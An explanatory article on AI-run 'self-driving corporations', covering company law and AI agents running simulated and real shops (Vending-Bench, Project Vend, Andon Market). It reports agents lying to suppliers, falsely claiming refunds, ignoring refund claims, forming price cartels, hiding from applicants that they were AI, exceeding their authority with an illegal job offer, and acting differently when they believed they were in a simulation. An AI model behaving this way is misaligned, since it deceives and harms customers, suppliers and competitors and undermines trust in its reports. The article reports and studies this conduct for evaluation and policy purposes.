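# Fully self-driving corporations: how close they are and how the law could control them

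## What is a fully self-driving corporation?

A fully self-driving corporation is a company in which artificial intelligence (AI) makes all the decisions, from routine orders and payments to those that a board of directors now makes. The term comes from *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), by the Oxford law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller, who used it for a company with AI in place of humans at the top of the hierarchy. They meant "self-driving" as a loose metaphor and said they were not drawing a direct analogy with cars. No such company existed when they wrote, and they argued that lawmakers should think about the rules before one did.

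Fully self-driving corporations are as much a legal subject as a technical one. A company can own a van or sign a lease, which software cannot do, but it has always needed a person to act for it. If software is allowed to take that person's place, it can in practice use all the company's powers, and the company no longer has the people who now answer for its conduct.

### The company law behind the idea

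Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, calls companies legal fictions that arise from a kind of collective imagination. The fiction is useful because it gives a company legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. The Marburg law professor Florian Möslein, in *Robots in the Boardroom*, lists legal personality first among five features that companies share worldwide. He takes the list from a comparative textbook that Armour co-wrote.

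Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. If a company holds £20,000 and owes a garage £50,000, the garage can take the £20,000 and ordinarily has no claim on the shareholders for the rest. Shares can change hands without disturbing the business, and shareholders have the votes and the profits, typically in proportion to the capital they put in. Most importantly here, shareholders do not run the company. They periodically elect a board of directors, which has authority over everything except the most fundamental decisions. In a large company, the board hands most of the work to executives and supervises them.

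Directors owe duties in return. In Delaware, whose company law many American businesses choose, these are duties of care and loyalty, which include a duty of oversight. Under the 1996 *Caremark* decision, the board must satisfy itself that timely, accurate information about the company's performance and legal compliance reaches the people in charge. If that information points to trouble, the board must investigate and put it right. Courts enforce this duty lightly, since directors are liable only for a failure bad enough to cast doubt on their good faith. But the board cannot pass the duty on to anyone else, as Delaware's Supreme Court stressed in 2019. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026), an article for the International Bar Association, reports that in most legal systems directors may likewise take advice from AI but remain responsible for the decision.

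Much of this machinery exists because managers handle other people's money and so have a conflict of interest. A thousand shareholders with small stakes cannot easily band together to monitor them, so managers may be tempted to look after themselves, for example through inflated pay or a takeover that mainly enlarges the company they run. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs, and Armour and Eidenmüller explain much of core company law as an attempt to reduce them.

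They argue that this conflict matters less when AI replaces the managers, because an algorithm has no interests of its own and only pursues the goal that people set for it. Choosing that goal becomes the hard part. Shareholder value is relatively easy to define, but the "best interests of the company", the aim German law sets for the management board, is much harder. A human board can use its discretion to interpret such a vague aim. For an optimising program, someone would have to specify how much the share price counts, over what period, and which aim takes priority when two conflict.

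The argument assumes that the software follows its goal exactly. This fairly describes the optimising programs for which the argument was made in 2019. Whether it also describes systems that take instructions in ordinary language is an empirical question. If those systems don't follow their goals exactly, something like the old conflict between managers and investors returns, with the software in the managers' role.

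### From advice to decision

Armour and Eidenmüller describe a progression from assisted to augmented to autonomous AI. *Assisted* AI supports and improves decisions that people already make, while *augmented* AI enables people to do new things. Their examples of these two stages, which they do not strictly separate, include software that picks out promising sales leads and an IBM tool that projects possible futures so that executives can test a strategy against them. *Autonomous* AI makes the decision itself. In 2019 they saw autonomous AI as a real possibility only for certain limited functions, and they did not expect the AI of the day to replace top executives.

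The law handles the first two stages fairly well because a person still makes the decisions and is responsible for the results. Directors do have more to oversee, since someone has to choose the data a model learns from, test its predictions, and notice when it optimizes for something easy to measure, such as this quarter's turnover, while neglecting long-term risks that are hard to measure. The essay calls these tasks "data governance" and argues that directors who do not understand them cannot do their job properly.

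That reasoning fails at the third stage, because a company without directors has no one to hold a duty of oversight. The step from augmented to autonomous AI therefore matters much more to a lawyer than the step from assisted to augmented, although an engineer might see only a gradual improvement in the same software.

### The robotaxi as a company

The essay predicted that autonomous management would appear first in a self-driving subsidiary, a company with a narrow purpose that is run by AI and owned by a parent company with human directors. The narrow purpose makes this feasible, because an AI that is worse than people in many respects may still manage a company well if the company only faces the kinds of decisions at which the AI excels. One candidate the essay mentions is the single-purpose company that banks and other financial firms already set up for securitisation, which typically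 holds a pool of loans and sells securities backed by them.

The other candidate is a taxi business in which passengers order self-driving cars through an app. Each car has its own company, run by software that decides where to send the car, processes orders and bills passengers. A firm with 500 cars could then consist of a parent and 500 subsidiaries. Automation would raise productivity if it worked, and separate incorporation would make each car's business easier to follow. It would also confine the claims from a crash to the company that operated the car. Owners would welcome that limit, but the main problem for an injured pedestrian is that a company with one car and little cash may be unable to pay.

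Dmitry Kaminskiy, who manages a Hong Kong investment fund, had described something similar in a 2017 interview with the Nikkei Asian Review, republished as Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*. In his version, a municipality sets up a taxi company for its citizens, with self-driving cars, an algorithm that determines when they need maintenance, and an algorithm instead of a director. The company would not have to make a profit and could charge less. His taxis and the Oxford ones could run on identical software but would behave differently because their owners had set different goals.

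An *independent* self-driving corporation has no parent company, and so no human directors above it. A self-driving subsidiary does have human directors above it, at its parent, and the parent's investors may have recourse against them for deciding to automate the subsidiary if they dislike the results. This helps outsiders less, because nobody inside the subsidiary made the decision that harmed them.

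Armour and Eidenmüller regard the subsidiary as an intermediate step and expect competition to push companies to become fully self-driving. Once algorithms manage better than people, they argue, keeping the people is inefficient, and profit-maximising firms will have to remove them where the law allows it. This seems plausible for costs, but it leaves out the possibility that lenders, insurers and large customers will pay extra to deal with a company where they can hold a human responsible. In that case, a human board might survive for commercial reasons long after algorithms had become better managers.

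### What AI would have to take over

People can mean several things when they say that AI "runs" a company, and separating those meanings makes claims about self-driving companies easier to judge. The example in each row is the robotaxi.

| What people hand to AI | In the robotaxi company | Does "fully self-driving" require it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily operations | Dispatching the car, billing passengers | Yes |
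| Management of staff and money | Hiring a cleaner, paying for repairs, setting a budget | Yes |
| Strategy | Moving to another city, replacing the car, closing the business | Yes |
| Founding | Registering the company and fixing its purpose | No |
| Ownership | Holding the shares, voting them, receiving the profits | No |

In a fully self-driving corporation, AI handles all operations, management and strategy, which is the work that employees, executives and directors do today. A company whose software handles every booking while a human board chooses which cities to operate in is heavily automated but not fully self-driving.

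The essay assumes, however, that people still found and own the corporation. It proposes that founders declare a permitted purpose when they register the company, and it includes shareholders in its discussion of who should pay for harm. The word "fully" is therefore somewhat overstated, since a fully self-driving corporation may have a human founder who chose its goal and human shareholders who receive its dividends.

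Those shareholders may also keep the power to replace the AI, which is a real check if they use it. But an owner who rewrites the software's instructions every week is managing the company, so it is no longer fully self-driving. An AI that founded companies and held their shares itself would go well beyond what the term requires.

The same distinctions, not the number of agents or employees, separate a self-driving corporation from a one-person firm that makes heavy use of AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, web browsers and payment accounts. A woman who owns an online shop might have twenty agents to write the advertisements, answer customers and reorder stock. Her shop is not self-driving, even if AI does more of the work there than in the robotaxi company, because she decides what it sells, can overrule any of the agents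 and, as its director, owes the duties described above.

The case is harder a year later, when she has stopped reading the agents' proposals and approves them all. She is still legally the director, and neglecting her duties does not release her from them. But the shop is now self-driving in practice, which the register of directors would not show.

### Vital, an algorithm on the board

Conversely, a company can claim a greater role for its software than the law has granted. The best-known case is Kaminskiy's own fund, Deep Knowledge Ventures, which announced in May 2014 that it had put an algorithm on its board. The algorithm, Vital (Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences), assessed biotechnology companies in which the fund might invest. A blog post for corporate lawyers, *Talk About Board Diversity! An Artificial Intelligence Director!* (2014), quotes the press release as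 calling Vital "an equal member of its Board of Directors".

Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* then reported that Vital would be the sixth member and would vote on investments like the other members. Some people doubted this at once, including the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who told the BBC that the voting was a gimmick. Klee repeated his remark in the Daily Dot the same year.

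By 2017, Kaminskiy himself described Vital's role more modestly. In the interview that Appier republished, he said that the fund treated Vital as a board member "with observer status". An observer ordinarily follows the board's discussions but has no vote. Möslein confirms that Vital never became a director under Hong Kong law, and it is hard to see how it could have. According to the Hong Kong Companies Registry, every private company has needed at least one human director since 3 March 2014, about ten weeks before the announcement (companies registered under the older law had six months to comply). The rule allows additional directors, and some private companies may appoint another company to the board, but a computer program is neither a human being nor a company.

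Vital still had something close to a veto, because the human directors had agreed among themselves to make no investment without its corroboration. Kaminskiy said that his team could not find the marks of a successful biotechnology company, but that after analysing thousands of companies they could identify parameters that predicted failure. He credited Vital with saving the fund from bankruptcy by keeping it out of "overhyped projects". The only source for this is Kaminskiy himself, who was promoting a second version of the software at the time.

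Even if Vital's veto was real, it lasted only as long as the humans wanted it. Fortune (2019) found that the fund had changed its focus and no longer used the algorithm. In the Oxford essay's terms, Vital assisted the board's decisions. It may not have counted as AI at all, since Möslein cites a collaborator at the fund who said in 2014 that it did not yet deserve to be called that.

Despite the correction, Bana and Julka repeated the original story in August 2026, writing that Vital had earned "actual voting rights" and citing the same Nikkei interview in which Kaminskiy calls it an observer. Their list of later appointments therefore needs some care. It includes Aiden Insight, a non-voting observer that International Holding Company of Abu Dhabi announced in 2024. They also report that in 2025 Kazakhstan gave an AI an independent seat, with a vote, on the board of its sovereign wealth fund,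 Samruk-Kazyna, which would go well beyond Vital's role. Confirming that would require the fund's charter, the Kazakh rules on who may be a director, and ideally the minutes of a meeting at which the AI's vote counted.

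## How well, and how honestly, do AI agents run a simulated business?

One way to test whether an AI agent could run a company is to give it a small business and count the money at the end. This is a more direct test than looking at an AI's seat on a board, which reveals little about that ability. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, runs such tests with simulated vending machines. It also publishes extracts from the agents' emails and written reasoning, which show how they made their money.

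### A year with one vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent receives $500 and has one simulated year to run a vending machine on a San Francisco street. Its instructions give it a name, Charles Paxton, and a fictional employer that will offer no help. Under those instructions, its main goal is to maximise profit, and only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, then emails them to negotiate prices and place orders. The goods arrive at a storage site, and the agent moves them into the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Card payments reach the agent's account automatically, but it has to collect the cash itself. The machine costs $2 a day, so an agent that buys drinks at $1.50 and sells them at $2.15 needs to sell four a day to cover the fee. If it fails to pay the fee for more than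 ten days in a row, the run ends early.

Andon Labs also operates real vending machines, and it added some of the problems it had with them to the simulation. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or advertise one deal and deliver another, and even honest suppliers charge as much as they can get. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds.

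None of this is very hard on any given day, but it is hard to keep up for a year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and an average of 60 to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). A model cannot process all of that text at once, so the agent has tools for taking notes and setting reminders. The score is the mean final balance over five runs, or six for the models that Andon Labs tested in late September 2026.

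The simulation therefore covers daily operations and the handling of money, two functions that AI would have to take over in a fully self-driving corporation. It involves little strategy, because the employer has already chosen the business, the location and the goal. The agent also has no staff to manage.

### How much the agents earn

Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record at $5,478 until Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Claude Opus 4.7 then reached $10,937, and in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 took the lead with $11,182. That last gain may have been luck, because the $245 difference is much smaller than the margins of error Andon Labs gives for the two scores, $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7.

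The next increase was much clearer. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had averaged $15,515, with a margin of $1,074. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) ranks the cheaper GPT-6 Sol second at $14,428. Among the other new models, Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, came next at $10,537, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at $9,235. Newer models do not always do better, since Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5.

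A capable person would probably still do far better than any of them. *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. Astra's balance is about a quarter of that. However, the estimate does not come from anyone playing the game for a year.

Andon Labs fits a straight line through the successive records and finds that the record has risen by $822 a month. At that rate it would reach $63,000 in a little under five years. The forecast is weak because a model that found much better suppliers, or worked out what customers want, could earn far more than the line predicts.

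The $63,000 also excludes wages, since the simulated company pays its manager nothing. A simulated year costs $810 in usage fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Paying a person would use up much of the human lead of about $47,000 if the machine took most of their working week, but would leave most of it if the machine took an hour a day.

### Rivals at the same location

In the Arena version of the test, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each agent separately. The contestants in the July 2026 round were Opus 5, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model than the GPT-6 Sol above. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that the agents were aware that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

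GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. These balances are weak evidence of how the models would do alone, because the agents were competing for the same customers. Press reports have confused the two tests. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the three competing machines and then gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, $11,182, which is its score from playing alone. TechFeed quotes a RuntimeWire headline in which Opus 5 colludes with its rivals "to win", but Opus 5 finished second against them.

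The collusion did happen. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol was the first to propose that nobody sell drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14 as well. Although GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the agreement first, it then complained to the simulation's management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

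Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel (an agreement among competitors to fix prices or share out the market) in all six of its Arena games. In some it tried to divide the products among the sellers, and it agreed to minimum prices while planning to undercut them on the most profitable items. It also offered rivals wholesale discounts on condition that they charged its preferred retail prices, and threatened a price war if they refused. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar coordination.

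Across all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts don't rank the agents by harm. An agent that breaks a pricing truce cheats its rivals, but its customers, whom competition law exists to protect, get cheaper drinks than if it had kept its word.

Withholding refunds harmed customers more clearly. Opus 5 paid out a total of $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games. Inc. Russia reports that the model never lied to customers directly but ignored claims it should have paid. Opus 4.6 had gone further and falsely told a customer that it had processed a refund.

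Collusion does not seem inevitable when agents share a market. In September, Andon Labs ran four Arena games between GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and none of the models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered colluding and rejected it about thirty times.

### What counts as a lie

Language models often misremember figures, so a wrong price in an email is not necessarily dishonest. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's written reasoning shows it made up the number on purpose.

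Several models lie to suppliers even by that standard. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked its current supplier for but not received. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, it lowered each price it had really paid by about 21% and said these were the prices of a distributor who had supplied it "for months", although the relationship had lasted about three weeks.

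Grok 4.7 also lies to rivals, and its notes include a policy of concealing duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol keeps goods that suppliers forgot to charge for and sells stock it had promised to withdraw. It is the first GPT model Andon Labs has seen lie to suppliers.

The law treats these acts differently. Competitors who agree on prices commit an offence in the United States, and a company that keeps goods it knows it has not paid for can expect a claim for the money. An invented quote is harder to classify, because human buyers bluff too, and whether a bluff amounts to fraud depends on the jurisdiction and the details. "Misconduct" in Andon Labs' posts therefore covers more than unlawful conduct.

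### Does dishonesty pay?

In May 2026, it looked as if better alignment, which roughly means behaving as people intend, might make agents worse at running a business. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) has the subtitle "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". Opus 4.8 still joined price-fixing schemes, though less often than its predecessors, and Andon Labs found none of the deception it had reported in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The model also earned much less.

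Most of the reasons were business mistakes rather than scruples. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left the machine mostly empty. In the Arena, where customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, it charged far more than its competitors for a Coke and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, citing "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

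Memory may explain part of this. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 produced so much text that it had to condense its record of events more than twice as often, and it did much better on a lower setting. According to a post collected by Backlist, Anthropic's system card, the technical document published with the model, describes weak robustness against adversarial agents, which fits the losses to fraudsters.

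Opus 4.8 may have paid suppliers more partly because it was more honest. Opus 4.7, which was willing to lie to suppliers, talked them down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Andon Labs does not separate the effect of lying from that of ordinary bargaining skill.

Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 behaved worse and still earned little. The model lied to a supplier about a competing quote, planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock, and was the only model to initiate price collusion in five Arena games. It finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, and playing alone it made less money than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting.

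The table sets each model's solo balance beside the conduct that Andon Labs reported, from solo and Arena games together.

| Model | Mean balance playing alone | Reported conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept unpaid goods, did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, ignored refund claims, colluded |
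| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds, colluded |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, did not collude |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor and undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, did not collude |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited real prices, never accepted collusion |
| Claude Fable 5 | Outside the top ten | Lied to a supplier, initiated collusion |
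| Claude Opus 4.8 | Outside the top ten | Colluded less than earlier models, no deception found |

There is no clear relationship between the two columns. The most profitable model is one that never lied, and the two models outside the top ten behaved quite differently from each other. The models' order also depends on the test. GPT-5.5 made about $3,400 less than Opus 4.7 when each played alone, but it beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called its tactics clean. Altman was promoting his own company's model, but Andon Labs found that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real.

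Collusion did not go with higher total earnings in Arena either. The three July agents formed cartels and ended with about $17,600 between them, while the three September agents did not collude and ended with about $26,600. The two groups were different models, so this does not prove that cartels lose money.

The table also doesn't prove that honesty costs nothing. Opus 5.5 saved 35 cents a can with a false quote, and would presumably have earned a little less without it. The models differ so much in skill that comparing them would hide an effect that small. A proper test would run one model many times under the same conditions, with and without an instruction to obey the law, and compare the balances. Andon Labs has instead compared different models under one instruction.

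The simulation also makes misconduct more profitable than it would be in a real business. An agent that ignores a refund claim keeps the money in its final balance, and the claim disappears when the year ends. A real company would still owe the money. The score also leaves out the supplier lawsuits and price-fixing fines that a real company might face.

### What the instructions explain

Andon Labs' instructions may partly explain this behaviour, since an agent told that only its bank balance matters has little reason to pay refunds. But every model received the same goal, and they pursued it very differently. GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying, while Fable 5 proposed cartels and made much less.

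Armour and Eidenmüller claim that an algorithm has no interests of its own and only pursues the goal that people set. The misconduct that Andon Labs describes partly supports this claim, because it was meant to increase the employer's balance. Nobody reports an agent that diverted the takings to itself, as a dishonest human manager might. But the goal did not determine whom the agent would cheat to reach it. An owner who chooses a model also chooses habits that the instructions don't mention, and suppliers and customers bear most of the consequences.

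Economists have also found that small changes in wording matter. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), a preprint, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on language models repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, where they could see earlier prices and profits. The agents could not communicate and were not told to collude, but they still settled on prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions pushed those prices higher. The agents' written plans suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars.

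In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had already found high prices of this kind with much simpler programs that learned by trial and error. High prices are therefore possible without emails like those in the Arena, but the emails make the collusion much easier to detect because an investigator can read the agreement. An investigator of the agents in the 2024 experiment would have found only two sellers with similar prices.

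### No referee

The Arena's agents could report each other to management, but according to Inc. Russia, management accepted every complaint and never intervened. An agent could learn over the year that reports had no effect. Few human markets are so permissive, and it is unclear how many cartels would have survived a single credible fine.

Opus 4.8's reasoning suggests that penalties might work on some models. Before it joined one price agreement, its reasoning mentioned a tool for reporting unfair behaviour and concluded that the rules did not prohibit coordination. It then raised its prices for core drinks by about 34%. It rejected a similar deal another time as risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs observes that Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse misconduct because of the possible consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity.

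Fable 5 would lie and collude, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily others could detect an act than on how much harm the act would do. If so, penalties would deter the agents mainly from the offences that are already easiest to catch.

### Small samples and simulated customers

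Five Arena games were too few to compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, so Andon Labs ran 24 more, 12 with each model. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 games and Opus 4.8 in 4. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. The result is suggestive but would not meet the usual standard for a scientific finding. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers have said that the benchmark offers individual observations and is not a sufficient basis for confident comparisons of how trustworthy the models are.

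These observations also come from a single company, which designs the simulation, runs the games and selects the extracts. The developers' own tests can give a different impression. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had presented Opus 5 in July as the least deceptive of its recent models, days before reports of its cartels appeared. Both findings could be correct, because a model may be honest with its user and still deceive a wholesaler on the user's behalf.

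The models' written reasoning also shows that they often recognise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". An agent that cheats customers it believes are imaginary might still treat real ones well.

Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, rejects this as a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models reliably do. An agent that mistook a real shop for a simulation could cheat real customers for the same reason that Fable 5 gave. The opposite mistake would matter less because it would not affect real customers.

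## What happened when AI agents ran real businesses?

Trials with real customers and real bills settle some of the doubts about simulations, but their results are harder to interpret. People have to sign the lease, carry the boxes and make the coffee, and they often end up making decisions too. Revenue therefore means little without an account of what the agent controlled and what humans did.

### The shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

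In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, which they called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the shop developed. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, over Slack. It could not pay for anything itself, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a human before each purchase. People from Andon Labs delivered the goods and filled the shelves.

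The first phase lost money. Claudius charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point, but Anthropic found that it did not reliably learn from such mistakes. It also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. In its *Safety Report August 2025*, Andon Labs conceded that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

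These faults are almost the opposite of those in the simulated games, where agents ignored refund claims and lied to suppliers. Anthropic suspects that Claudius's training to be helpful made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. The simulated agents were mostly newer models with different instructions, so the difference may not come from dealing with real customers.

### Which changes brought a profit

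Business improved in the second phase. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

Anthropic counts fixed procedures among the most useful changes. Claudius used to answer requests for new products immediately, with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Once it had to research both first, prices and delivery times increased, but the quotes were realistic. New tools also helped: the inventory system always showed what each item had cost, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident, and payment links let Claudius collect the money before it ordered anything.

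A second agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. It also made money on some of the tungsten cubes, which had lost money in the first phase. This became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave the cubes itself. Anthropic thinks the clear division of work between the two agents contributed to these profits.

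Some of the improvement came from the customers, who had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic changed the models, instructions and tools over the same months, so its explanation of what worked is an informed judgement that doesn't measure each change's effect. Anthropic also doesn't itemise the shop's costs. If the profit leaves out the fees for running the models, or the time Andon Labs spent stacking shelves, an independent owner would have earned less.

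Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs claimed in an interview with Fortune (2026) that humans could hardly run the vending machine better. But he was assessing his own company's operation, which sold to colleagues in an office and paid no rent.

### Why the AI chief executive helped little

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. Cash turned down more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers.

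The AI agent acting as the shop's chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, more than 800 times in all. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which cost the shop all the revenue from a sale. Some nights it and the agent running the shop drifted from business into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic tightened their instructions. Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

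Its explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and so shared many blind spots. In a fully self-driving corporation, software would have to do the supervising that a board does now, and a second copy of the manager adds little oversight if the same bad arguments persuade it. The fixed procedures worked better, probably because they required Claudius to look up the price no matter how charming the customer was.

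### An illegal wage and an impostor

Even after the shop was improved, Claudius made offers that could have put a real company in breach of the law. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee pointed this out and added that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius backed down, saying the chief executive would have to approve the job anyway, and nobody worked at that wage.

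Cash, the AI chief executive, could miss legal problems. When an engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, Cash was enthusiastic and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price was higher, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would pay the shop. Cash and the other agent involved were ready to go ahead until another member of staff told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958, bans such contracts.

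Claudius was also easily confused about who was in charge. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Someone then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to take back control. A company whose manager accepts claims of authority so readily could be defrauded by anyone who lies convincingly.

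Saporiti recounts in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* that Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom, and that the reporters quickly talked the agent into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation 5. The reporters were trying to break the system. Ordinary customers would put in less effort, but a business open to the public has to withstand the few customers who do try to break it.

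### Andon Market

Andon Labs gave an agent much more to manage in its next trial. On 10 April 2026, the company opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district selling books, candles, games and snacks. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave the agent, called Luna, $100,000 and a payment card, and told it to make a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

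The AI agent Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours and suppliers. It found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also interviewed job applicants, but did not always tell them it was an AI. The Ukrainian site Bzh.life, citing a Bloomberg story, reports that one applicant apologised for not being able to see her interviewer's face, and Luna replied that it didn't have one.

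*On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website written in Luna's voice, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. Luna asks "the Board" about strategic uncertainties or broken tools. Petersson has said that Luna has full autonomy apart from the lease, but Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases.

The shop's staff do more than manual work. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum interview in which a clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because doing so would have left the sales floor unattended. Luna also kept asking him to pick up a loose coaster that was actually an electrical cover built into the floor. He still called Luna a decent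 manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

The shop worked less well for customers. A reporter from SFGATE found it empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. He couldn't buy a can of Olipop from the clerk and had to order it from Luna through a telephone receiver. Luna apparently misheard the name and told him that the shop did not sell lollipops.

### Where the $100,000 went

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that shortly after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget remained. The trade publication etailment (2026), drawing on reports by t3n and Der Spiegel, puts revenue at about $20,000 and the fees Andon Labs owed Anthropic for the model at about the same. SFGATE's reporter, however, judged that revenue lagged far behind the AI costs, so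 the two may not have been equal.

None of these reports makes clear whether Luna's budget covers rent and wages, but arithmetic suggests that it doesn't cover both. The wages below are illustrative and assume that the two full-time employees Fortune mentioned earned $20 an hour.

| Item | Five months |
| --- | --- |
| Sales | +$20,000 |
| AI fees | −$20,000 |
| Rent, at $7,500 a month | −$37,500 |
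| Wages, two full-time staff | about −$35,000 |
| Result before stock, decoration and other bills | about −$72,500 |

The budget fell by only about $40,000. If the shop's revenue went back into it, Luna could have spent only about $60,000 in total, which is less than rent and wages alone. Even if Andon Labs paid all the wages separately, rent and AI fees would total $57,500, leaving $2,500 to decorate and stock the shop. Andon Labs therefore probably pays a large part of the costs outside the published budget, which would make the real loss much bigger than $40,000.

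Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, Bzh.life reports, but sales were roughly $130 a day. High prices probably hurt sales. Luna charged $48 for Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally sells for $25. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few staff for busy weekends.

Still, a boutique with that rent might lose money under a human manager too, and Andon Labs has no human-run shop to compare it with. The store lead also told Axios that they were not pushing sales and wanted to see what went right and wrong (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). The AI bill is more informative. Luna's fees of $4,000 a month were about equal to the shop's revenue, before the cost of the goods it sold, and exceeded the cost of a full-time clerk at the wage assumed above.

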